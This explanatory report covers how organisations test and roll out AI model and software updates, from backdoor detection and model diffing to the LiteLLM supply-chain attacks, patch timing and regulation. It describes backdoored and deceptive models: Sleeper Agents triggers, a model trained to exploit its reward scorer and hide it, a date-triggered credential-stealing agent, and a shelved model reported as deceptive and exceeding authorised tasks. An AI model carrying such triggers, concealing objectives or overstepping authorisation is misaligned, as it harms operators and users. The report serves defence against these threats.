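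In both experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and included it in the test prompts. Someone checking a new update doesn't know the trigger, and a probe has nothing to detect if no prompt activates the backdoor. Probes may therefore be more useful after installation, when they can be run on every real prompt, including one from an attacker.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A hidden objective can influence a model's behaviour in many situations without any single trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective.

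The three teams that found it had access to the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, studied the model's internal features and tried to provoke revealing answers. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies, like most customers of a closed model.

All four teams examined the same altered model, so the exercise did not measure a false-alarm rate. A team that expects to find something wrong might produce a convincing theory even about a clean model. These audits also take a lot of skilled work, and few organisations could repeat one for every update.

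### Comparing the new model with the old one

When a model is an update, the tester has an earlier version whose behaviour is already familiar. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this with ordinary software, where a reviewer reads the 50 lines that changed, not the whole program. A list of changed weights is unreadable, so the tester has to compare what the two models do. One way to proceed is:

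1. Give both versions the same prompts, including samples of real work and tests for known problems.
2. Run the old version twice as well. Models often vary their wording at random, and this shows how much difference to expect by chance.
3. Group the remaining differences into patterns, such as more flattery or fewer refusals.
4. Test each pattern on new prompts, because some will be coincidences.
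5. Ask whether the stated purpose of the update explains each pattern that remains.

A language model can do much of the sorting in the third step. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that such simple methods compare well with more elaborate ones. The simple methods need only the models' answers, so customers of a closed model can use them if the supplier keeps the old version available.

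Rare changes may not appear in any of the answers. The interpretability company Goodfire proposes exaggerating the difference between the versions. For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a *logit*, and the method calculates

$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how strong the exaggeration is. Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model produces it about 9% of the time, so a tester needs dozens of samples to see it instead of thousands. This works less well for a backdoor with a precise trigger, because without the trigger the two versions may give almost identical scores.

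A tester with access to the weights can also compare the models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that roughly correspond to concepts. Anthropic's tool separates the features both models share from those only one has. The researchers then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether it controls a behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for pro-government censorship that Meta's Llama 3.1 lacked, and weakening it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The tool found this feature in all five attempts.

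A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a few may matter, so the tool has the same problem with false alarms as a package scanner. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but its researchers had not yet tried it on leading models.

An earlier method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is designed for two versions of the same model and isolated the features behind both *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. It also requires the models' training data, which a supplier has but a customer usually doesn't.

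Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors without using the training data or the trigger. They take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't activate it. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. For an update, the old version would be a natural choice of trusted model.

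One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed on them, and those related to the trigger came near the top. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. For a copy of one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

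The test was not entirely blind, because the researchers had specified a few of the groups themselves to be close to the triggers. The method ranks prompts but doesn't decide whether a model is backdoored. Even a clean update would have top-ranked prompts, and a person would have to judge whether they pointed to a backdoor.

Comparing an update with the old version will not reveal a backdoor if both versions contain it and no test prompt activates it. The first version an organisation installs therefore deserves closer examination than later ones.

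### A test sequence for a model update

Test order matters because loading a malicious file can compromise the machine that runs the later tests. Testers should also test the model as it will run, with its adapter, prompt template and compression in place, since some backdoors appear only after these are applied.

| Step | Question it answers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the signature and build record | Did the files come from the expected supplier and process? | An update from a supplier that an attacker controls |
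| 2. Scan the files without loading them | Is there code that would run on loading? | Code the scanner doesn't recognise; any backdoor in the weights |
| 3. Run the model in a sandbox with fake credentials | Does it, or the software around it, try to steal data or contact a server? | Code that waits or recognises the test; a trigger nobody tried |
| 4. Repeat all earlier tests and add one for the new fix | Does the fix work, and do the old ones still hold? | Anything the tests don't cover |
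| 5. Compare its answers with the old version's | What else has changed? | Behaviour in both versions; changes that no prompt brings out |
| 6. Search the weights for triggers and compare internal features | Is there hidden behaviour that no test prompt has activated? | A backdoor the model doesn't recite and whose internal traces are faint |

Customers of a closed model can usually do only steps 4 and 5, plus a sandbox test of any agent they build around it. They have to rely on the supplier for the rest.

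In step 3, testers should vary the conditions an attacker might use as a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that steals credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so a test with the clock set to another year would have missed the theft. The company's real name, its usual file paths and the tools the agent will have are also worth including in the tests.

A backdoor could pass all six steps if someone planted it at the supplier before the build record began, both versions contain it, and its trigger is a rare phrase that the model never recites. An operator can still limit the damage by controlling what the model can do. *SilentCall* also tests defences that inspect each of the agent's requests to use a tool, and these can block credential theft even if nobody finds the trigger.

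## Measured risks of installing early and installing late

While these tests run, the operator keeps using the old version with its known flaws. An operator who skips them and installs the update immediately may be among the first victims of a malicious release. Data exists on both risks, but most of it comes from detected attacks.

### How many packages would have accepted the March release

The count of about 47,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions matches FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which analyzed PyPI's download logs. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8 and 14,532 of version 1.82.7 in 46 minutes. Version 1.82.8 alone was downloaded about six times as often as any safe version.

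FutureSearch also found 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency. The version requirements of 2,054 of them, or 88%, would have allowed a malicious version.

| What the package required | Packages | Accepted a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that stopped earlier | 74 | No |
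| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

A minimum version gives no protection here, because the malicious release is usually the newest.

The 88% is the share of packages that would accept the malicious version, not the share of computers that received malware. Someone still had to newly install one of these packages during the attack. Many of them are libraries, which have a good reason not to pin an exact version, because nobody can install two libraries together if they require different exact versions of LiteLLM. But FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, so it missed packages that bring in LiteLLM through another package.

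Pinning versions works better in the finished application. Its developers can use a *lock file*, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. Anyone who installed from a lock file made before the attack was safe, whatever version range the libraries allowed. But a library's own lock file does not protect people who install that library.

The security company CloudSEK gave a much larger estimate of 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines affected. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that these figures are reconstructed exposure and need independent verification, so they are not counts of confirmed breaches. The number of pipelines is also more than three times the 119,000 downloads that PyPI counted. One download can serve several pipelines if a company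 keeps a local copy, but the gap suggests that many of the 430,000 pipelines could have installed the malware and did not.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

LiteLLM also shows the danger of waiting. Attackers targeted a flaw in its database code about 36 hours after a public index listed the advisory. A user who delayed every new version for three days would still have been waiting for the fix when the attacks began.

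*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes another LiteLLM flaw, which let strangers use the tools a company had connected to its proxy. Attackers tried to exploit it on decoy servers belonging to Wiz. The same research found that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet required no password or accepted the default master key, and installing patches quickly does little to protect a server that still accepts the default key.

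Figures from the security company Rapid7 suggest that 36 hours is fast but not extraordinary. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Both figures cover only flaws that attackers used, so they don't measure the chance that attackers will use a given flaw.

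Google's measurements look even worse. The average time from patch to exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives the latest estimate as −7 days, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. A few early attacks can pull this average down a long way. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after its patch, the average is also −7 days. Installing both patches quickly would still protect most users from the second attack and end their exposure to the first.

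### How AI shortens the time

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a patched program, find what changed, and write an attack that works against anyone who has not updated. This used to take days or weeks of skilled work, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*.

In a test by Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview turned Firefox patches into eight working attacks in about 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. The first attack was ready less than an hour after the patch became public. Firefox users could not have installed the fix by then, because the repaired browser came out 18 days later. In a second test, the model found 18 of 21 Windows flaws in under six hours without the source code.

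AI agents can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw after the developer told them roughly what it concerned. Criminals have also begun to automate exploitation. Google and its security company Mandiant found an AI framework that exploits patched flaws with no human involved (Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

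The number of real attacks that AI has sped up is less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. That figure may be too low, because victims usually see the attack but not the tool used to write it.

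### Three days to patch

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded in June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies. CISA (2026) bases them on four factors:

- whether outsiders can reach the system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used
- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack
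- whether the attack gives partial or total control

Depending on the risk a flaw poses, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch it, or can wait for the next major upgrade. According to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), the three-day limit, which includes weekends, applies to a known exploited flaw on a public system if the attack can be automated or gives total control. CISA used to allow 14 to 21 days, in most cases, for flaws already under attack. The LiteLLM flaw that Shriki describes is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws.

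The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, stresses that they are maximums. CISA was already setting short deadlines in October, including one that left agencies two days, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker has already broken in, which makes sense if exploitation often starts before the patch. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the recommended order is for staff to save the contents of the machine's memory, then install the patch, both within 24 hours, and report their findings within 72 hours.

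In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls these timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Wiley points out that a three-day limit assumes a patch exists, and worries that other organisations will apply the same schedule to every flaw. The second concern is reasonable, because CISA chose three days for a small group of flaws so that agencies could leave the rest until later.

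### Flawed models that stay in use

Models have a slower version of this problem, because warnings about them often do not reach the people who use them. Nguyen and colleagues traced 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models to 21,313 places in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories and to 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face. People have also fine-tuned some of them into 419 further models.

A scanner warned that loading one sentiment-classification model could run an attacker's code. The model appears in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and only four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants have moved to the safetensors format. If the maker repaired the original, someone would still have to rebuild each descendant.

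The totals probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests, and hardly anyone would deploy it. The study also counted models at a single point in time, so it shows that developers use flagged models despite public warnings, but it doesn't measure how long they take to stop.

### Pins and cooldowns

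An operator who pins every package doesn't automatically receive malicious updates or patches. Someone has to change the pin to install a patch, and in a busy team that may take months.

A *cooldown* is a compromise between installing early and installing late. The installer ignores any version that has been public for less than a set time, such as three days in PyPI's example. If the registry removes a malicious version within that time, the user never receives it. The installer uv supports cooldowns directly, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, added them in July 2025. Dependabot can set different delays for major, minor and bug-fix releases, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).

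The table applies two cooldowns to eight known attacks. The time for each attack runs from the release to its removal, or to its discovery in the PyTorch and XZ Utils cases.

| Malicious release | Time | 3-day cooldown | 14-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
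| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | About 12 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| PyTorch nightly dependency, 2022 | 5 days | Too short | Avoids it |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | About a week | Too short | Avoids it |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | Too short | Too short |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than eight months | Too short | Too short |

Critics object that a cooldown works only if someone else examines the update first. If everyone waited three days, the malware would go undiscovered for those three days, and they would all install it on the fourth.

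The usual reply is that automated scanners check packages without waiting. PyPI works with outside researchers who regularly scan packages, and it automatically quarantined the malicious telnyx releases in response to reports from its trusted reporters. A security company's scanner also installed Claude Mythos 5's package while it was public. This was bad for the company, but it shows that someone was checking.

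This answers only part of the objection. The March LiteLLM malware was exposed by users who had installed it, and they would not have installed it yet if everyone had used cooldowns. Scanners might have found it anyway, perhaps some hours later. They would have much more trouble with malware like the XZ Utils backdoor, where the harmful part looked like test data. A cooldown therefore protects best against crude malware in popular packages, the kind used in most known attacks on AI packages.

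Waiting to install an update probably protects much less against tampered model weights. Model-sharing sites scan for code that runs when a model is loaded, but few outsiders search each new model for a learned backdoor, so two weeks may pass without anyone checking for one. Customers of a closed model can delay an update only if the supplier lets them stay on an older version.

### Staged rollout and rollback

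In a *staged rollout*, an operator installs an update on a few machines, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. This also limits the damage from honest mistakes.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which makes security software for companies, sent a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows machines. About 8.5 million crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

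CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on the main program. But it sent configuration files like the faulty one to everyone at once, and a bug in the program that checked the file caused it to be accepted. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. AI operators could easily repeat the mistake with changes to prompts, filter rules and routing, which also look too small to need a staged rollout.

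The first group of machines to install an update must be large enough to reveal a fault. With 50 machines, a fault that affects 5% of machines has a 92% chance of appearing, but one that affects 1% has only a 39% chance. The group should also include every important configuration, because 50 identical machines may all lack the feature that fails.

Malware that quietly steals credentials would pass through every stage unnoticed. Even the noisy March malware would have stolen the first group's keys before anyone reacted, though the other machines would have been safe.

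*Rollback* means going back to the previous version, which is possible only if the operator kept it. For a model, this includes the matching adapter, prompt template and compressed file. Rollback also brings back whatever flaw the update fixed. It cannot recover keys stolen by a malicious update, so the operator has to replace those as well.

### What a delay costs

How long to wait depends on the update, as a simple calculation shows. Let $m$ be the probability that a release is malicious, and $a$ the probability that attackers would eventually break in through a flaw it fixes if the operator never installed it. After a delay of $d$ days, the expected number of break-ins per million updates is

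$$H(d) = 10^6\,\big[\,m\,S(d) + a\,F(d)\,\big]$$

$S(d)$ is the share of malicious releases that nobody has caught after $d$ days, and $F(d)$ is the share of those eventual break-ins that happen by then. The example makes these assumptions:

- One release in 10,000 is malicious, so $m = 0.0001$.
- $S(d)$ follows the eight attacks in the table above, so half survive three days and a quarter survive 14.
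- $F(d)$ follows Rapid7's figure of 71% within a week, at a constant daily rate. This gives $F(d) = 1 - 0.29^{d/7}$, or 41% after three days and 92% after 14.
- For a routine update, $a$ is 1 in 100,000, because it may quietly fix a flaw. For an urgent fix on a server that anyone can reach, $a$ is 1 in 100.
- Every break-in does the same harm, and nobody makes an honest mistake.

| Delay | Routine update | Urgent fix |
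|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 3 days | 54 | About 4,170 |
| 14 days | 34 | About 9,180 |

For routine updates, the longest delay is the safest and cuts expected harm by about two thirds. For the urgent fix, a three-day delay increases expected harm about 40 times, so a single rule for both would be badly wrong for one of them.

The exact numbers deserve little trust. Eight attacks are a small and unrepresentative sample, and nobody knows the true value of $m$. Rapid7 measured when exploitation began anywhere, while a particular server may come under attack later. But the conclusion does not depend on precise values. Under these assumptions, a three-day wait beats immediate installation only if

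$$a < \frac{1 - S(3)}{F(3)}\,m \approx 1.2\,m$$

Waiting is safer when a break-in through the old flaw is at most slightly more likely than a malicious release. Even if attackers learned to disguise malware as urgent fixes and made $m$ ten times higher, installing immediately would still be much safer for the exposed server.

### A separate rule for urgent fixes

Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, according to PyPI. Deciding which updates qualify is difficult. If the supplier's own label is enough, an attacker who controls the release can write "urgent security fix" and avoid the delay.

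The exception should therefore require evidence from another source, such as CISA's catalogue or an advisory that an independent body has reviewed. It should also cover only the earliest version that contains the fix. If version 1.4.1 fixed the flaw two weeks ago and version 1.4.6 came out this morning, the operator can install 1.4.1 immediately, and 1.4.6 can wait like any other update.

Outside evidence would not have helped with Ultralytics 8.3.42, a fix released in good faith that carried the same malware as the version it replaced. Quick checks of the file itself might have caught it. In the example above, delaying the urgent fix by six hours adds about 430 break-ins per million updates, while perfect checks could prevent at most 100. Automatic checks that take minutes, such as verifying the signature and comparing the package with its source, are easier to justify.

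An operator who wants more time before installing can make the old version harder to attack, for example by turning off the vulnerable feature or taking the server off the internet. CISA's directive allows for this, and the deadline can change once outsiders cannot reach the system. If such a step reduced $a$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a three-day wait would lead to about 91 break-ins per million, slightly fewer than immediate installation would. The operator would have to do without the feature or the server for those three days.

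### Private early patches

Suppliers can also try to give users the patch before attackers can study it. LiteLLM did this in October 2026 with a temporary registry, as a trial for the permanent one it announced afterwards. Jensen and colleagues say that attacks used to follow advisories, but that they now assume attacks follow releases.

On 6 October, LiteLLM finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only customers with an enterprise licence. Anyone who could reach such a customer's proxy could become its administrator and, on some set-ups, run code on the machine. LiteLLM gave customers credentials for a private registry containing repaired versions, and published the fix on 27 October.

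Jensen and colleagues consider the trial a success, but it lasted a week longer than planned because the team struggled to reach every customer and confirm that each had upgraded. The team also had to build, test and publish every release twice. This extra work may have added to the pressure that led the team to relax its release approvals shortly before the attack of 21 October.

The attacker copied the owner's GitHub token four days after the private period began. Someone with that access could have read any unreleased fix stored in the project's repositories, so keeping early patches secret depends on the security of the supplier's own systems.

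The researchers who scan PyPI cannot see the private registry's files, so customers have to rely more on the registry itself. A cooldown there achieves little unless a customer examines the new version during the wait.

LiteLLM in turn has to trust its customers, since any of them could leak the patch. If 500 customers each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be

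$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

Schneier's example suggests that a message urging customers to upgrade a particular component might leak enough information to an AI agent, even without the patch.

In the October trial, a leak would have endangered only customers who could already get the fix. If a flaw affected everyone, a leak would also endanger users of the free version, who would have no fix to install. LiteLLM is considering how to include them in the private registry, but each added user could also leak the patch.

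## Standards, laws and certificates for updates

LiteLLM set its own rules for its private patches, but standards and laws now cover much of what suppliers do with updates. Some involve certificates, and a certificate's value depends on what the assessor examined.

A *product certificate* states that a particular version passed particular tests. Under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic software, a laboratory tests one version of a module, and a changed version generally needs its own validation. A *process certificate* states that an organisation follows certain procedures, such as reviewing every change, but it doesn't show that any particular release is sound. Some official marks involve no outside assessor. For most products, EU cybersecurity law lets manufacturers assess and declare compliance themselves.

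### NIST's rules for patches

Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, set out NIST's advice on installing patches. It is a guideline for US federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else. They recommend the following order:

1. Confirm that the patch is authentic and that nobody has altered it.
2. Test it.
3. Install it on a few machines, and widen the rollout if nothing goes wrong.
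4. Keep watching the patched software, because a change in its behaviour may reveal that the patch itself was compromised.

For emergencies, Souppaya and Scarfone keep this order but shorten the trial on the first machines to a few minutes to a few hours. They also tell organisations to prepare other protections, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, in case a patch is late, faulty or malicious.

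In August 2025, following an executive order on cybersecurity, NIST (2025) added three controls to its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to make updates more secure. One sets a format for security logs, and another calls for systems designed to keep working during an attack. The third, root cause analysis, requires an organisation to find out why an update failed and correct the cause. This matters because a fix released before the cause is found may itself be infected, as happened when the Ultralytics maintainers released theirs.

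However, few organisations have to adopt the new controls, because NIST did not add them to its *baselines*, the minimum sets of controls for systems at different levels of risk.

Many cloud providers must meet an older control on fixing flaws to win federal approval. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* requires them to test each update "for effectiveness and potential side effects before installation", and to install security updates within a set time. An update that repaired its flaw, broke nothing and secretly stole passwords could pass such a test. The explanatory notes, in the unofficial copy at myctrl.tools, add that organisations should check that an update comes from an authorised source before downloading it. That check would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages, which came from the project's usual page on PyPI.

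### Guidance written for AI

The international guide from NCSC-NZ is voluntary. Its March 2026 revision added advice on quarantine and on performance tests, according to the list of changes from NCSC-NZ and its partners.

The quarantine advice covers external data, not patches. Staff should store new data on an isolated system, scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The same routine would suit a new adapter or weight file.

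NCSC-NZ's advice on performance tests applies directly to updates. It recommends testing a model when it arrives and at intervals afterwards, because an unexpected change in results can indicate poisoning. The organisation using the model must also protect its reference data, because an attacker who can edit the expected answers can make a tampered model appear normal.

Two other parts of the guide look weaker given the experiments described earlier. The guide suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use because these changes can disrupt hidden malware, but they can also activate a backdoor designed to exploit them. An organisation that follows this advice should therefore retest the altered model. The guide also recommends rebuilding a model from its components and comparing checksums, which can work for compression but rarely works for training.

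The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is voluntary guidance from an industry group that applies to the stages before release. Different teams often handle pre-training, fine-tuning and deployment, and an insider could alter the model while it is stored between stages. The group therefore recommends signing every *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights) and verifying the signature before the next stage begins. It also advises developers to pin the packages they use for training and keep a tamper-evident record of how much data came from each source.

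The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests recording which software functions a model's program normally calls during training and testing. If the program later tries to open a file or network connection it never used before, an alarm goes off. This could catch some malicious behaviour that appears only after installation, though theft would be harder to detect in an agent that normally opens files and connections.

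*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest of these documents and the least finished. It is a voluntary first draft that builds on NIST's catalogue. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a proposed level of protection for AI developers against the most capable state attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

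Under the draft, the most valuable models stay in isolated areas called *weight enclaves*. Only code that has passed tests and carries a signature may run there, and the AI chips reject unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Models that do research can run experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

An attacker would struggle greatly to slip an ordinary malicious package into such a place. But approved code can still load backdoored weights, so the draft also requires developers to isolate and screen all outside data before training on it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They ask developers to record which detector version examined each dataset, so that old data can be rescanned when detectors improve. Operators could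 usefully keep the same record for each model version they approve.

Under the draft, a laboratory's own security chief would certify that its buildings meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would give meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but the draft leaves the question open.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is binding on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under the Act as adopted, most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

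- fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge
- distribute updates through a secure mechanism
- keep a list of the software's components that covers at least its direct dependencies
- support a product for at least five years, unless people are expected to use it for less time
- deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible.

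The last duty lets users of ordinary software install a fix without accepting unrelated changes that might break something. It is much harder to meet for a model, because fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse one kind of request can also change its tone or accuracy, and the customer receives all these changes in the same file. A filter or a learned prefix is easier to deliver separately, although a prefix can also affect answers unrelated to the flaw.

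The Act generally requires consumer products to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Its preamble exempts components and products for professional networks, so operators could still apply a cooldown to most of the packages in an AI server. The exemption is sensible because automatic installation would also deliver hijacked updates.

Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into a manufacturer's security update channel. The manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of such an incident, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month of that notice. If the authorities publish totals, these reports could eventually give researchers a better count of malicious updates than the public record does.

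The Act doesn't cover every AI system. It excludes open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, and generally excludes services that customers use only through a website. It may still cover a hosted model that a product, such as a phone app, needs in order to work. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers a file of model weights sold alone.

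### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding too, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

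A small repair to the surrounding code will often fall outside this definition. But the provider may not know whether new weights have changed the system's accuracy or security until it tests them, so it may have to do much of a new assessment just to find out whether it needs one.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the law lists by name, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. A system that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The first such standard for the Act, published in October 2026, covers how a provider manages quality across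 its organisation. The others are still in development, so providers have no recognised standard for how accurate or secure the system itself must be.

It is also not settled which updates count as substantial. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank on regulation.

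The Act could also discourage suppliers from making large improvements to old systems, including those that would make the systems safer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a large improvement could end the exemption.

For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as a rough test. A company that alters someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This is a reasonable way to assign those duties but a poor guide to danger. JFrog's credential-stealing adapter, for example, used far less than a third.

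### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with this problem early, because medical devices already use models that their makers want to retrain. Fully reviewing every new version would be slow and would leave patients with an older, possibly worse one. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI. Manufacturers don't have to submit a plan, but they can use one to skip a new review only if they follow it as approved.

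Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and expects to retrain it for new makes of scanner. The scheme works as follows:

1. The company describes each change it intends to make. "Retrain on images from scanner X to find more small bleeds" is specific enough to assess, whereas "improve the model" is not.
2. It writes a protocol for making each change. This covers where the new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach hospitals.
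3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorises both.
5. When the company later retrains the model, it follows the protocol and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company documents the result and releases the update without another submission.
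6. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the program to look for tumours, may need a new review.

The FDA does its slow review once, before anyone needs the update. The company also has to set the pass marks before it sees the results, which makes it harder to lower them for a disappointing model.

The protocol must also limit repeated attempts. Suppose the pass mark is no failures in 3,000 fresh test cases, and a model really fails once in a thousand. It has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company keeps producing equally poor versions and testing each on new cases, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is

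$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

A sound plan would therefore count failed attempts and demand stronger evidence after each one.

An approved plan does not protect against a hijacked update. A backdoored model could meet the protocol's accuracy requirement for detecting bleeding and still miss it in any scan that carries the attacker's mark. The manufacturer still has to secure its data and release pipeline, and a hospital's device should verify the update's signature.

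The AI Act has a similar provision. Future changes that a provider describes in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications later, and the Act explicitly extends this to systems that keep learning after they are sold. The provision works best for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a brain-scan program, because the maker can list nearly everything the system should do. The supplier of a general-purpose assistant can't do that, but it might still plan for one type of patch, for example by promising that a new refusal rule won't change answers to a large sample of unrelated questions beyond their normal variation.

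### Release gates at AI laboratories

AI companies also run their own checks before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a series of reviews, including one that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The company also prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

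At least one model has failed alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in those tests, Reuters reported in September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

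This is a marked change from April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because the update's measured results and a trial with users looked good. Shelving Astra was costly, so it is fairly good evidence that the newer reviews can stop a release.

It is weaker evidence that they would stop a malicious one, because deception that appears across ordinary tests is far easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. OpenAI also sets the standard and decides whether its own model meets it, so passing the review is not independent certification.

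A review also helps only with changes that go through it. Someone at xAI bypassed the company's review and changed Grok's instructions without changing the model. Changes to prompts, filters and routing can get a shorter review than a new model does, but the deployment software should block any that haven't been reviewed.

### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licence.

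In practice it may be closer to one. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

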